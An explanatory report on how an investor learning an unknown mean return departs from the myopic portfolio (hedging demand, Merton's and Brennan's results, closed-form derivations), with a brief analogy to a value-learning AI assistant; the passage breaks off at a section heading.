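# Does an AI that is still learning what people want act on its current best guess? Hedging demand, experimentation and risk attitude

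## What are a myopic policy, a hedging demand and a value-learning agent?

In investment theory, hedging demand is the amount an investor adds to or removes from a position because current gains and losses tend to coincide with news about how good future investments will be. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, a value-learning agent starts out uncertain what a person wants, assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and revises them based on what the person does and says. Both fields deal with how to act on an estimate that is still improving.

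An investor thinks a stock will return 3.5 percent a period on average, against 2 percent on a safe bond, but she has watched the stock only briefly and could be very wrong. An AI assistant that looks after somebody's email can answer routine messages without asking first, but it is unsure how much the user values this. Both could act on their current best guess as if it were true, and change course when the guess changes. For the investor that policy is usually wrong, even though she will see tomorrow's price whatever she holds today. Whether she should hold more or less than her best guess suggests depends on her attitude to risk. No published work appears to apply this result to value learning, so anyone who wants the comparison has to derive it and construct the worked examples.

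### Updating a normal belief

Write μ for the stock's true average return. The investor's belief about μ is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m₀, her best estimate, and variance v₀, her remaining uncertainty. She then sees one return x, which equals μ plus normal noise of known variance σ². Bayes' theorem gives her a new normal belief, with

1/v₁ = 1/v₀ + 1/σ²

m₁ = m₀ + K(x − m₀), where K = v₀/(v₀ + σ²).

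The reciprocals of the variances add, so every observation narrows the belief. The estimate moves a fraction K of the way towards the new observation, and K is large when the variance of the old belief is large compared with the variance of the noise.

Suppose the investor's estimate is 3.5 percent, the noise variance is 0.001, and her prior is worth two observations, so that v₀ = 0.0005 and K = 1/3. These numbers come from *A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection and Revision* (Winkler and Barry, 1973), an early attempt to bring this kind of updating into portfolio choice. If the first return is 6.5 percent, the estimate rises to 4.5 percent and its variance falls to 0.00033. A return of 0.5 percent would have lowered the estimate to 2.5 percent and left the same variance. The investor can therefore calculate in advance how her uncertainty will shrink, but her estimate depends on the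 returns she happens to get. If she owns the stock, a good return makes her both richer and more optimistic.

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant. The unknown is now the reward parameter θ, the number that determines how good each action is for the user, and x might be the user's rating of a reply.

### Risk aversion and its usual forms

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk by the shape of its utility function U, which assigns a value to each level of wealth W. If the curve flattens as wealth grows, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and a fair bet lowers expected utility because the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. The standard measure of this curvature is relative risk aversion, R = −W·U″(W)/U′(W), which is about the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth rises by one percent.

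With constant relative risk aversion, R is the same at every level of wealth and U(W) = W^(1−R)/(1−R). This formula is undefined at R = 1, where logarithmic utility, U(W) = log W, is used instead. An investor with 100 dollars who must bet 50 on a fair coin toss will end up with 150 or 50. If she is risk-neutral (R = 0), this gamble is worth the same to her as keeping the 100 dollars. It is worth a sure payment of about 93 dollars at R = ½, 87 at R = 1 and 67 at R = 3.

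Exponential utility, U(G) = −exp(−βG), keeps absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, constant at β, rather than keeping relative risk aversion constant. It suits an agent that adds up a total reward G, since G may be negative and there is no stock of wealth to measure it against. When G is normally distributed, the agent would accept a sure amount equal to the mean of G minus β/2 times its variance in exchange for G. As β shrinks to zero, the variance penalty disappears and the agent becomes risk-neutral. A negative β, with the sign in front of the exponential reversed, describes an agent that likes risk.

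### Merton's rule and the myopic policy

How much of the stock should an investor hold if she does know μ? The economist Robert Merton answered this for continuous trading in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969) and, more generally, in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model* (1971). Put a fraction a of wealth in the stock and the rest in a safe asset paying r. Over a short interval the stock adds a(μ − r) to expected growth, and the risk costs the investor ½Ra²σ². The gain rises in proportion to a and the cost with its square, so there is a best point between them:

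a = (μ − r)/(Rσ²).

Cochrane (2007), in *Portfolio Theory*, uses rough figures for the American stock market: an expected return 8 percentage points above the safe rate and a volatility σ of 16 percent. Then (μ − r)/σ² is 0.08/0.0256, or 3.125. An investor with R = 3.125 puts everything in stocks, and one with R of about 5.2 holds the conventional 60 percent. If returns have the same distribution every year, the investor's horizon makes no difference.

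In practice nobody knows μ. Cochrane calculates that even fifty years of data at that volatility leave a standard error of 2.26 percentage points on the average return. Raising or lowering the 8 points by one standard error changes the R = 3.125 investor's holding from 100 percent of her wealth to about 128 or 72 percent, respectively.

A simple fix is to replace μ with the current estimate m. Whether this counts as the myopic policy depends on which of two meanings "myopic" has. Winkler and Barry call a decision-maker myopic if he "never looks more than one period into the future". Such a person accounts for uncertainty about μ during the coming period and updates afterwards. In a looser usage, a myopic investor treats today's estimate as certain and final. In this report, the myopic policy is the action that would be best if only the present period counted.

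The two definitions differ in discrete periods. Suppose each period lasts h years, and v is the variance of the belief about the annual mean. Ordinary noise partly cancels over the period, so its variance is σ²h. An error in the estimated mean is the same at every moment and never cancels, so it adds vh². The one-period investor therefore faces a variance of σ²h + vh², and her best fraction is roughly (m − r)/(R(σ² + vh)). As h shrinks to zero, the vh term vanishes, leaving Merton's rule with m in place of μ, so the two definitions agree in continuous time.

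In Cochrane's illustration, the annual mean has a standard error of 5 points and volatility is 20 percent. Over one day, doubt about the mean amounts to 0.014 points, which is negligible against about 1 point of ordinary noise. Over ten years, it is 50 points against 63. (The draft mistakenly prints 200 for the last figure; volatility grows with the square root of the horizon.) With Winkler and Barry's inputs, the doubt matters even over a single period, raising the variance of the next return from 0.001 to 0.0015. By the rough formula, an investor with R = 20 would hold 75 percent in the stock if she treated her estimate of the mean as certain, and 50 percent if she optimised for one period with the doubt included. This 25-point gap comes from the riskier next return, not from learning, so it is not part of hedging demand.

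### When looking one period ahead is enough

The first theorems on myopic policies showed that they are often optimal. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, and Paul Samuelson a year later found that an investor with constant relative risk aversion does best by solving the one-period problem again and again if returns are independent from one period to the next. *A Simulation Approach to Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (Brandt, Goyal and colleagues, 2004) explains why. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion, the best expected utility attainable from next period onwards is the utility of next period's wealth multiplied by a factor, ψ, that depends only on how good the investment opportunities are by then. If returns are independent of ψ, the expectation of this product is the product of the expectations, so ψ doesn't affect the choice and the myopic policy is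 optimal. If returns and ψ move together, the expectation doesn't split this way, and the best policy generally changes. Brandt and colleagues define hedging demand as the difference between the dynamic and the myopic policy.

An investor who is still learning the mean return is in the second situation even when the returns are independent draws given the true mean. The opportunities she perceives depend on her estimate m, and every return shifts m.

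Logarithmic utility is the exception. The value splits into a sum instead of a product, and the part about future opportunities does not depend on today's portfolio, so the myopic rule is optimal however prices behave. Merton solved this case in 1971 but passed over it as "not an interesting one", because no assumption about prices could alter the rule. Brennan (1998), in *The Role of Learning in Dynamic Portfolio Decisions*, showed that the prospect of learning raises an investor's position if she is more risk-tolerant than the logarithmic investor and lowers it if she is less so.

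The general idea of hedging demand comes from Merton's *An Intertemporal Capital Asset Pricing Model* (1973), in which uncertain changes in future investment opportunities affect what people buy today. The textbook example is a long-term bond, whose price rises when interest rates fall and reinvesting earns less. A sufficiently risk-averse investor therefore holds more of it than its return alone would justify.

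The last pages of Merton's 1971 paper already consider an investor who is still learning. She has exponential utility of consumption, a safe return of zero and τ years of past prices from which to estimate the mean return. If she has T years to live, she should hold (τ/T)·ln(1 + T/τ) times what she would hold if she knew that her estimate was correct. With ten years of data and twenty years to live, that is 55 percent. With fifty years of data it is 84 percent, and the figure approaches 100 as the record lengthens. Because she trades continuously, the 45 percent reduction in the first case cannot come from extra risk over the next instant, so it is a hedging demand.

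The theory still lacked a general way to handle estimation until 1986, when three papers, by Detemple, by Dothan and Feldman, and by Gennotte, separated it from investment. The investor first computes her posterior mean and variance from the prices she has seen. She then solves an ordinary investment problem, treating the posterior mean as a known expected return that changes over time. With normal beliefs, this separation loses nothing, because the posterior mean and variance contain all the information that past prices give about μ. Bismuth, Guéant and Pu (2016), in *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty*, point out that learning runs forwards in time while optimisation works backwards from the end, and that combining them yields agents who decide "knowing that they will go on learning". A myopic agent learns just as much but decides without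 taking future learning into account. Explicit comparisons of the two kinds of agent remained scarce for a long time. *Learning and Portfolio Decisions* (2015) lists only four earlier works that attempted one analytically for prices driven by Brownian motion, the continuous form of normal noise.

### The value-learning agent

The email assistant fits the same outline. It starts with a belief about θ, updates it on evidence such as the user's approvals, corrections and choices, and picks an action by its expected value to the user, averaged over the possible values of θ. Its myopic policy is to send the replies that look best for today. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known formal model of this kind, treats the situation as a game in which the human and the machine pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.

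The investor learns passively, since she sees the stock's price whether or not she owns a share, but the assistant learns at least partly by acting, because the user can react to a reply only if the assistant sent one. The assistant's choices may also be hard to reverse, whereas the investor in the theory can sell again tomorrow at no cost. So an agent that departs from its best guess may be hedging, experimenting to learn more, or avoiding a choice it can't easily undo.

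Hedging demand requires a curved utility function and outcomes that carry information about future results. If a reply goes badly, the assistant loses something today and also learns to expect less from similar replies in the future. A strongly risk-averse agent may want less exposure to this combination of a present loss and worse prospects.

An agent can have reason to preserve options even if it is risk-neutral. Suppose deleting the user's old mail has a value to her of 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Deleting it now has an expected value of 2, so the myopic assistant deletes it. If the user's behaviour over the next week will reveal the true value anyway, an assistant that waits will delete the mail only if that value is 10, for an expected value of 6. A risk-neutral agent should therefore wait unless the delay would reduce the expected value by more than 4.

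Probing means choosing an action partly for the information it yields. An assistant might send an unprompted reply even if it expects a slightly negative reception, because the user's reaction could lead to months of useful work. The investor has no reason to probe, because her trades do not change the information she receives.

An agent's behaviour may not show which of these motives is at work. An assistant that sends fewer replies than its best guess recommends could be hedging, or holding back from something it cannot undo. It could also be probing, which would raise the number of replies and partly cancel the other effects. Setting the agent's risk aversion to zero, so that it simply adds up reward over time, helps to tell the motives apart because it removes the hedging but leaves the reasons to wait and to probe.

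## Why does an investor who is learning depart from the myopic position?

When a stock falls, an investor who owns it and doesn't know its average return becomes poorer and also expects less from the stock in future. The amount she holds today therefore affects how rich she will be when her prospects turn out to be good or bad. An investor who follows the myopic rule ignores this. The derivation below uses the simplest setting that shows the effect: one stock, one safe asset paying r, continuous trading without costs, and an investor with constant relative risk aversion R who cares only about her wealth T years from now.

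### How the estimate moves with the return

Over a short interval dt the stock returns μ dt plus noise with variance σ² dt. The investor expects m dt, and the difference between the actual return and m dt is the surprise. As the time between observations shrinks, the updating rule for normal beliefs becomes

dm = (v/σ²) × surprise, dv = −(v²/σ²) dt.

As in discrete periods, v falls on a fixed schedule, with 1/v growing by 1/σ² every year. If σ is 14 percent and the standard deviation of her belief about μ is 2.43 percentage points, a year in which the stock returns 14 points less than she expected lowers her estimate of μ by about 0.4 points.

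The investor can't predict the surprises, since anything she could predict would already be part of m, so to her they are noise with variance σ² a year. If she holds a fraction a of her wealth in the stock, a surprise of 1% changes her wealth by a × 1% and her estimate by v/σ² percentage points. The covariance between the two changes is therefore a × σ² × v/σ² = av a year. The noise variance cancels, leaving her holding, a, multiplied by her uncertainty about the mean, v.

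### The extra term

The best expected utility she can reach is W^(1−R)/(1−R) × ψ(m, t), where ψ is the factor introduced above for the quality of her opportunities. Call this product J. Over the next instant her choice of a affects the expected change in J in three ways:

- expected growth in wealth adds a(m − r) × W × ∂J/∂W;
- the variance of wealth adds ½a²σ² × W² × ∂²J/∂W², which is negative;
- the covariance between wealth and the estimate adds av × W × ∂²J/∂W∂m.

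Inserting the formula for J and dividing by W^(1−R)ψ leaves her with the problem of maximising

a(m − r) − ½Ra²σ² + av(ψₘ/ψ),

where ψₘ is the derivative of ψ with respect to m. Without the last term this is the problem that Merton's rule solves. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = (m − r)/(Rσ²) + [v/(Rσ²)] × (ψₘ/ψ).

The first part is the myopic position and the second is the hedging demand. The hedging demand disappears if she is certain of the mean (v = 0), or if a change in her estimate leaves ψ unchanged.

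### Why the sign changes at R = 1

If the estimated premium m − r is positive, a higher m improves the investor's prospects and raises J. When R is below 1, W^(1−R)/(1−R) is positive, so ψ must rise with m. This makes ψₘ positive, and she holds more than the myopic amount. When R is above 1, W^(1−R)/(1−R) is negative, so J can rise only if ψ falls. This makes ψₘ negative, and she holds less than the myopic amount. With logarithmic utility, J is a sum rather than a product, so the covariance term is zero and she holds exactly the myopic amount.

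The economic reason is that the value to her of an extra dollar today can depend on how good the stock turns out to be. Suppose every dollar grows to g dollars by the horizon, where g is large if the stock is good. An extra dollar today then becomes g dollars, but her wealth W also grows to gW, so each of those dollars adds utility in proportion to (gW)^(−R). The extra dollar is therefore worth g^(1−R) × W^(−R). If g is 4 under good prospects and 1 under poor ones, the extra dollar is worth twice as much under good prospects at R = ½, the same at R = 1, and a sixteenth as much at R = 3.

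Gains on the stock come with good news about the mean, and losses come with bad news. The R = 3 investor values extra money least after good news and most after bad news, so she buys less stock than the myopic position. The R = ½ investor values extra money most after good news, when she can invest it well, so she buys more.

### The closed form for a normal prior

The size of the hedging demand depends on ψ. Under the best policy the expected value of J doesn't change from one moment to the next, because J already includes everything she expects to gain. Writing x for m − r, this condition is

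ψₜ/[(1−R)ψ] + r + (x + vψₘ/ψ)²/(2Rσ²) + v²ψₘₘ/[2(1−R)σ²ψ] = 0,

where the first term is the effect of passing time, the third is the gain from holding the best position, and the last comes from the movements of the estimate. At the horizon ψ = 1.

With a normal prior the solution has the form ψ = exp(A + ½Bx²), where A and B depend only on time. Then ψₘ/ψ = Bx, and the optimal position equals the myopic position multiplied by c = 1 + vB. Collecting the terms in x² gives

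dB/dt = −(1−R)(1+vB)²/(Rσ²) − v²B²/σ².

Together with the schedule for v, this becomes an equation for the multiplier alone:

dc/dt = (v/σ²) × c(R − c)/R, with c = 1 at the horizon.

It is easier to solve for q = 1/c, which follows dq/dt = −(v/σ²)(q − 1/R). The gap q − 1/R thus shrinks at the proportional rate v/σ², and so does v itself. The two keep a constant ratio. Between now and the horizon v falls by a factor of 1 + k, where k = vT/σ². Since the gap is 1 − 1/R at the horizon, it must be (1 + k)(1 − 1/R) now. So q = 1 + (1 − 1/R)k, and dividing the myopic position by q gives the result:

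a = (m − r)/(σ²[R + (R − 1)k]).

The number k measures how much the investor has yet to see relative to what she already knows. If her prior comes from τ years of returns on the same stock, then v = σ²/τ and k is T/τ, the years ahead divided by the years of data. As T shrinks or τ grows, k approaches zero and the formula approaches Merton's rule with m in place of μ. When R = 1, the term with k drops out at every horizon.

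*Learning and Portfolio Decisions for HARA Investors* (Longo and Mainini, 2015) derives the same formula by a different route, for a wider family of utility functions that includes the exponential. An investor with exponential utility of final wealth should hold 1/(1 + k) of her myopic amount, whatever her β. With ten years of data and twenty to go, she should hold a third of that amount. Merton's 1971 learning investor, with the same ten and twenty years, holds 55 percent. Her share is larger because she spends her money along the way. Averaging 1/(1 + k) over spending dates between now and year twenty gives Merton's formula, (τ/T)·ln(1 + T/τ), exactly.

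### Brennan's numbers, recomputed

Brennan's 1998 article contains the best-known estimate of how much this matters. His investor has R = 3 and a 20-year horizon, and can invest in a stock with 14 percent volatility. If she were myopic, she would borrow to put 136 percent of her wealth in the stock. Brennan calculates that her optimal holding is 99.5 percent if her prior comes from 69 years of data, and 77 percent if it comes from 20 years.

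These figures need two corrections. Brennan's text gives the expected premium as 8.5 percentage points, but that would make the myopic holding 0.085/(3 × 0.0196), or 145 percent. A holding of 136 percent implies a premium of 8.0 points. The optimal holdings are also wrong. His two priors have standard deviations of 2.43 and 4.52 points, which give k = 0.60 and k = 2.08. With a premium of 8.0 points, the closed form gives holdings of 97 and 57 percent, where Brennan reports 99.5 and 77. With 8.5 points it would give 103 and 60, so the misprint does not explain the gap. Brennan solved his equation numerically, as Longo and Mainini note when they give the exact formula for his case, and approximation error is the most likely cause. The corrected effect of learning is larger than the published one, and with the shorter record it cuts the holding by more than half.

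The 69 and 20 years of data are also worth less here than they appear to be. The two standard deviations match a market with a volatility of 20.2 percent, since 20.2/√69 is 2.43 and 20.2/√20 is 4.52. For a stock with a volatility of 14 percent, priors this vague are worth only about 33 and 10 years of returns. If the stock is instead as volatile as the market, the myopic holding is 65 percent of wealth and the optimal holdings are 55 and 39 percent.

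The table shows how the percentage of wealth in the stock changes with risk aversion, for the same premium of 8 points, volatility of 14 percent and horizon of 20 years.

| R | Myopic | Prior from 69 years | Prior from 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 816 | 2,054 | no optimum |
| 0.8 | 510 | 601 | 1,066 |
| 1 | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| 3 | 136 | 97 | 57 |
| 10 | 41 | 26 | 14 |

The hedging demand shrinks as the horizon approaches. Suppose the R = 3 investor with the longer record starts at 97 percent and her estimate stays at 8 points. She holds 118 percent when ten years remain, 127 percent when five remain, and approaches 136 percent at the end. An observer who saw only her trades might think she was becoming more optimistic or less risk-averse, though neither her estimate nor her risk aversion has changed.

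### When no best position exists

One case in the table is empty because it has no finite optimum. For R below 1, the denominator of the closed form, R + (R − 1)k, falls as k grows, and it reaches zero at R = k/(1 + k). As R falls towards that value, the optimal position grows without limit. At or below it, the investor can reach infinite expected utility, so no finite position is optimal.

The threshold can be derived by supposing that the investor discovers μ at the outset and then follows Merton's rule. Given μ, her expected utility would be proportional to exp[(1−R)T(μ−r)²/(2Rσ²)], which for R below 1 grows without bound as μ becomes extreme. Her prior is normal, so the probability density of μ is proportional to exp[−(μ−m)²/(2v)], which makes extreme values unlikely. The average over all values of μ is finite only if the second exponent outweighs the first, which requires k < R/(1 −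 R), or R > k/(1 + k). The same limit applies to an investor who has to learn μ from prices. At R = ½ the condition is k < 1, so her horizon must be shorter than the record behind her prior.

Economists call strategies that reach infinite expected utility in finite time nirvana strategies, a term from Kim and Omberg, who encountered them in a model where the investor can observe the drift. Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2022), in *Well Posedness of Utility Maximization Problems Under Partial Information in a Market*, write that researchers often overlook whether an optimum exists or assume that it does. They derive conditions that guarantee one when the hidden mean varies randomly over time. They also point out that a nirvana strategy may even be a poor one, because its actual outcomes are finite and only the average over them is infinite.

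Kim and Omberg concluded that a model which permits such strategies does not describe reality properly. That seems right, since the problem comes from combining an unbounded belief about μ with a utility function that has no upper limit. A prior that excludes absurdly high returns removes the problem. It also doesn't arise for investors with R above 1, because their utility is bounded above, and most empirical estimates of R lie between 1 and 10.

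### Beliefs that are not normal

Let Θ = (μ − r)/σ be the price of risk, which is the expected premium per unit of volatility. Longo and Mainini show that, for a prior of any shape, a learning investor with constant relative risk aversion R should apply Merton's rule to a weighted average of the estimates of Θ that she may hold at the horizon, one for each possible final price. The weight on a final price is the probability it would have if the stock earned no premium, multiplied by F^(1/R). F is a likelihood ratio, the probability the investor assigns to that price divided by the probability it would have without a premium.

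At R = 1 the product is her own probability for that price. Since she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, the weighted average equals today's estimate and she is myopic. If she is sure that Θ is positive, high returns lead to both a large F and a high final estimate. An R below 1 raises the exponent and shifts weight towards those outcomes, so she invests as if her estimate were higher than it is. An R above 1 shifts weight away from them, so she invests as if it were lower.

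This is the core of the proof of the main theorem. If the investor is certain of the sign of Θ, the ratio of her optimal to her myopic position is always positive, equals 1 at logarithmic utility, and rises steadily with risk tolerance. The range of her prior also limits the ratio. For example, if she knows that Θ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, her optimal position is between a third of the myopic position and three times it, whatever her attitude to risk.

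The condition on the sign is necessary in general. Suppose an investor thinks that Θ is 0.8 with probability one fifth and −0.2 with probability four fifths. The expected premium is zero, so her myopic position is zero too. She could profit from −0.2 by selling the stock short (borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later), but 0.8 is a far better opportunity. A rising price is therefore good news, because it makes 0.8 more likely. An investor with R = 3 hedges by selling short, and one with R = ½ buys. If the probability of 0.8 were slightly higher, the myopic position would be a small purchase, but the R = 3 investor would still sell short.

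A normal prior also allows both signs, but the theorem's conclusions still hold in this exceptional case. With a normal prior, ψ depends only on the square of m − r, so positive and negative estimated premiums of the same size offer equally good prospects. If the estimated premium is negative, the investor sells short. A price rise then costs her money and moves her estimate closer to zero, where her opportunities are worse. With R above 1, she shorts less than the myopic investor does, so her holding of the stock is higher (less negative). Longo and Mainini therefore correct Brennan's claim about who holds more and who holds less by applying it to the absolute size of the position.

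They also disprove an earlier conjecture that hedging demand always rises with risk tolerance, although the total position does when the price of risk is positive. Hedging demand is zero at R = 1, negative for larger R, and approaches zero again as R goes to infinity, because an extremely risk-averse investor holds almost no stock and has almost nothing to hedge. For a normal prior, the closed form shows that learning reduces the stock position most, in percentage points of wealth, at R = 1 + 1/√(1 + k). With Brennan's longer record, that is R = 1.79, where the reduction is 48 points. It is 39 points at R = 3 and 14 at R = 10. As a share of the myopic position, the reduction keeps growing with R, from 29 percent at R = 3 to 35 percent at R = 10, but never exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 38 percent here.

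### Very long horizons

With a long enough horizon, the departure from the best guess becomes extreme. *Extremal Behavior of Long-Term Investors with Power Utility* (Bäuerle and Grether, 2017) studies an investor who has a finite list of possible values for μ, all above the safe rate, and assigns a probability to each. As the horizon goes to infinity, an investor with R above 1 invests today as if she knew that μ was the lowest value on the list, and one with R below 1 invests as if she knew it was the highest. In the limit, her choice doesn't depend on the returns she has seen so far or on the probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

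Compound growth explains why. If Θ is the true price of risk and the investor knows it, her expected utility is proportional to exp[(1−R)Θ²T/(2R)]. For R above 1, utility is negative and shrinks towards zero over time, most slowly in the worst case, where Θ is closest to zero. After enough years, nearly all the expected disutility comes from that case, however improbable it was at the start. For R below 1, utility is positive and grows fastest in the best case, which eventually accounts for nearly all the expected utility.

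The horizon may have to be very long before the optimal initial holding comes close to its limit. *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and Mahayni, 2023) uses an example in which the mean return μ is either 3 or 9 percent with equal probability, the safe rate is zero and σ is 15 percent. At R = 2, the myopic holding is 133 percent of wealth. An investor would hold 67 percent if they knew the mean was 3 percent, and 200 percent if they knew it was 9 percent. The optimal initial holding works out at about 111 percent for a 10-year horizon and 78 percent for a 40-year horizon, which is still about 11 points above the limit. If the 3 percent mean had a probability of only one percent, the horizon would have to be about 57 years for that case to contribute as much to expected disutility as the 9 percent case.

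Bäuerle and Mahayni describe the choice as a trade-off between speculating on the better case and hedging against the worse one. The logarithmic investor is neutral between the two, and a longer horizon or a wider gap between the cases moves other investors' choices further from hers. Bäuerle and Mahayni also extend the limit to many stocks, where the worst case is the one whose vector of prices of risk is shortest. This is because short selling lets an investor profit from negative premiums as well as positive ones, so she does badly only when premiums are close to zero.

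This also explains why, in the closed form, the optimal position of an investor with R above 1 and a normal prior tends to zero as k grows. The worst premium possible under a normal belief is exactly zero, and an investor who knew the premium was zero would hold no stock.

### What it costs to ignore the hedge

A myopic investor loses much less than the gap between 136 and 97 percent of wealth suggests. She maximises an expression that is quadratic in a, so a position that is off by Δ costs her about ½Rσ²Δ² a year. For Brennan's investor with the longer record, Δ starts at 0.39, which costs about 0.45 percent of wealth a year. After ten years, if the estimate has not changed, Δ has fallen to 0.18 and the annual cost to 0.1 percent.

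Longo and Mainini (2017), in *Welfare effects of information and rationality in portfolio decisions under parameter uncertainty*, calculate the total effect of learning over the whole horizon and call it "marginal". They compare a rational investor with a myopic one and with an unconditional one, who never updates her estimate. With Brennan's inputs and R = 3, the rational investor would give up 6.5 percent of her initial wealth to know the true mean. The myopic investor would give up 2.2 percent to follow the optimal policy for the next 20 years, and the unconditional investor would give up 11.3 percent to become myopic, so revising the estimate is worth about five times as much as anticipating the revisions.

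Myopia costs more when the investor knows less. With the prior from 20 years of data, the cost under the formulas of Longo and Mainini is 5.8 percent of initial wealth, which is still modest given that the investor's position is more than twice the optimal size. The cost also rises steeply with the horizon. For R = 4 and the longer record, it is 0.07 percent over 5 years, 0.4 percent over 10, 2 percent over 20 and 4.3 percent over 30. For any R above 1, it approaches 100 percent as the horizon grows. For R below 1, it approaches 100 percent as the horizon nears the point where an optimum no longer exists.

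Newer work with a different market model also finds that myopic investing loses little over short horizons. In *Portfolio Optimization with Interacting Fast and Slow Latent Drift Factors*, Eccles and Lee (2026) study a trader who bets on the gap between two related prices. The gap's expected change depends on two hidden factors, one fast and one slow. They measure the share of the gain from optimal trading that the trader forgoes by holding only the myopic portfolio. For power utility with R = 2, 5 and 10 and for exponential utility, that share is below 1 percent over one year, 0.8 to 2.4 percent over five years, and 2.1 to 6.5 percent over ten. At each horizon, the trader with R = 2 loses the least and the trader with exponential utility loses the most. However, these figures don't measure the effect of shrinking uncertainty. The hidden factors keep moving, and the trader starts with the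 level of uncertainty she will always have, so her estimates change but never become more precise.

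## Is it learning that changes the first choice, or the unknown itself?

The hedging demand looks like a response to learning. The investor knows that her estimate will move with her wealth, so she adjusts her holding in advance. Bismuth and colleagues call the small opening position of an investor with exponential utility the "learning-anticipation effect", and say that this investor "waits for more precise estimates of the drift". One way to test this explanation is to remove the learning and see whether the opening position changes.

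### An investor who never updates

Keep the stock, the safe asset, the normal belief about μ and the horizon T as before, but suppose the investor will never revise her belief. She chooses a fraction a today and trades continuously to keep it there. For a given μ, the logarithm of her wealth grows by r + a(μ − r) − ½a²σ² a year, plus noise. (The last term is the drag of volatility on compound growth: a 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves 99 percent.) Because she doesn't know μ, the logarithm of her final wealth is normal with

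mean M = log W₀ + [r + a(m − r) − ½a²σ²]T

variance S = a²σ²T + a²vT².

Her expected utility is exp[(1−R)M + ½(1−R)²S]/(1−R). Whether R is above or below 1, this is largest when M + ½(1−R)S is largest. Inserting M and S, dropping the terms without a and dividing by T leaves

a(m − r) − ½Ra²σ² − ½(R − 1)a²vT.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (m − r)/(Rσ² + (R − 1)vT) = (m − r)/(σ²[R + (R − 1)k]), with k = vT/σ².

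This is exactly the learning investor's opening position. With Brennan's inputs, R = 3 and the longer record, both investors start with 97 percent of their wealth in the stock, compared with 136 percent for a myopic investor. For exponential utility and a constant discounted amount in the stock, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + k) of the myopic amount, which again matches the learner's. The investor in Bismuth and colleagues' paper would start with an equally small position if he expected his estimates never to improve.

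The adjustment comes from the term a²vT². The same μ governs the return in every period, so an error in its estimate repeats every year and doesn't average out. The returns of any two future years therefore have covariance v when viewed from today, whether or not the investor plans to update on them. An investor with R above 1 dislikes the extra variance and holds less. An investor with R below 1 likes it, because an increase in log wealth adds more dollars than an equal decrease removes. A logarithmic investor cares only about M, which does not contain v.

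The ability to react to news leaves the investor's first position unchanged because, under a normal prior, updating raises her certainty equivalent (the sure final wealth she would accept instead) by a percentage that depends on R and k but not on her current estimate m. The hedging term depends only on how the value of her prospects changes with m, so this increase doesn't affect it.

Learning does change the later positions. The investor who never updates stays at 97 percent for twenty years. After ten years the learner would hold 118 percent if her estimate were unchanged, but it will typically have moved up or down by about 1.2 points. By Longo and Mainini's formula for later dates, she would then hold 135 percent if it had risen or 101 percent if it had fallen.

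These later adjustments are worth less than one might expect. In Longo and Mainini's 2017 comparison, an investor who never updates would give up 11.3 percent of her initial wealth to become myopic, but she holds 136 percent throughout. If she held 97 percent throughout, she would lose only 1.7 percent relative to the optimal policy, slightly less than the 2.2 percent lost by the myopic investor, who does update. Most of the 11.3 percent therefore came from holding too much, so it doesn't support the earlier conclusion that revising the estimate is worth five times as much as anticipating the revisions. Updating matters more when the prior is vague. With the shorter record, the best constant holding loses 8.6 percent and the myopic policy loses 5.8 percent.

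Learning also helps only on average. *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (Pohlschmidt and Zhu, 2026) compares investors with exponential utility who learn from prices with those who don't. Even the investor who doesn't learn holds less because of doubt about the mean. Averaged over the investor's own belief, learning always has positive value. For a particular true mean, though, revisions help only if the initial estimate was far enough off, and otherwise they just move the position around. Over short horizons, the learner does worse whenever the squared error of the initial estimate is less than half the variance of the belief, which has a probability of about 52 percent if the belief is normal.

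### How much difference does future information make?

The learner and the non-learner match exactly only if the prior is normal. *Optimal dynamic portfolio risk with first-order and second-order predictability* (Gollier, 2002) gives an example with a simpler unknown. An urn contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look the same. In Gollier's version with the stronger bias, one kind lands heads three times in four and the other once in four. The gambler wins twice her stake on heads and loses it on tails, and she may also take the other side of the bet. She has R = 2 and plays twice.

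If the casino draws a new coin for each toss, a gambler should bet 12.1 percent of her wealth on the first one. Gollier reports that she should bet 9.49 percent if the casino uses the same coin for both, but solving his equations gives 10.6 percent. If the coin is the same but she must fix one percentage for both tosses in advance, she can't learn from the first toss and should bet 10.7 percent. Nearly all of the reduction from 12.1 to 10.6 percent therefore comes from using the same unknown coin for both tosses.

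The table compares this game with Brennan's investor and with Bäuerle and Mahayni's example, in which the mean return is 3 or 9 percent with equal probability. In the last column, the investor is told the true mean immediately after the first trade, and the gambler is told the type of coin immediately after the first toss. All figures are opening positions as a percentage of wealth.

| | Myopic | Never updates | Learns from returns | Learns the truth at once |
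|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, R = 3, 20 years | 136 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Mean of 3 or 9 percent, R = 2, 10 years | 133 | 112 | 111 | 108 |
| Mean of 3 or 9 percent, R = 2, 40 years | 133 | 83 | 78 | 72 |
| Two tosses of one coin, R = 2 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

With the normal prior, no amount of future information changes the opening position. In the other cases it has some effect. Over forty years, the shared unknown lowers the holding by 50 points, and learning from returns lowers it by another 5. "Learning-induced" is therefore a poor name for the whole shift, though it fits a small part of it when the prior is not normal.

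A position can also grow as the horizon approaches without any learning. In *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity*, Balter, Mahayni and Schweizer compare the best strategy that an investor could commit to in advance with the best one that she would still want to follow later. The committed strategy resembles Merton's, while the other gradually becomes riskier. An investor with ordinary power utility also takes more risk over time if she keeps her belief fixed but replans at every moment, knowing that she will do so again. With Brennan's inputs and the longer record, her position starts at 91 percent and rises to 136 percent, because fewer years remain in which an error in her estimate can repeat.

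### Estimation risk

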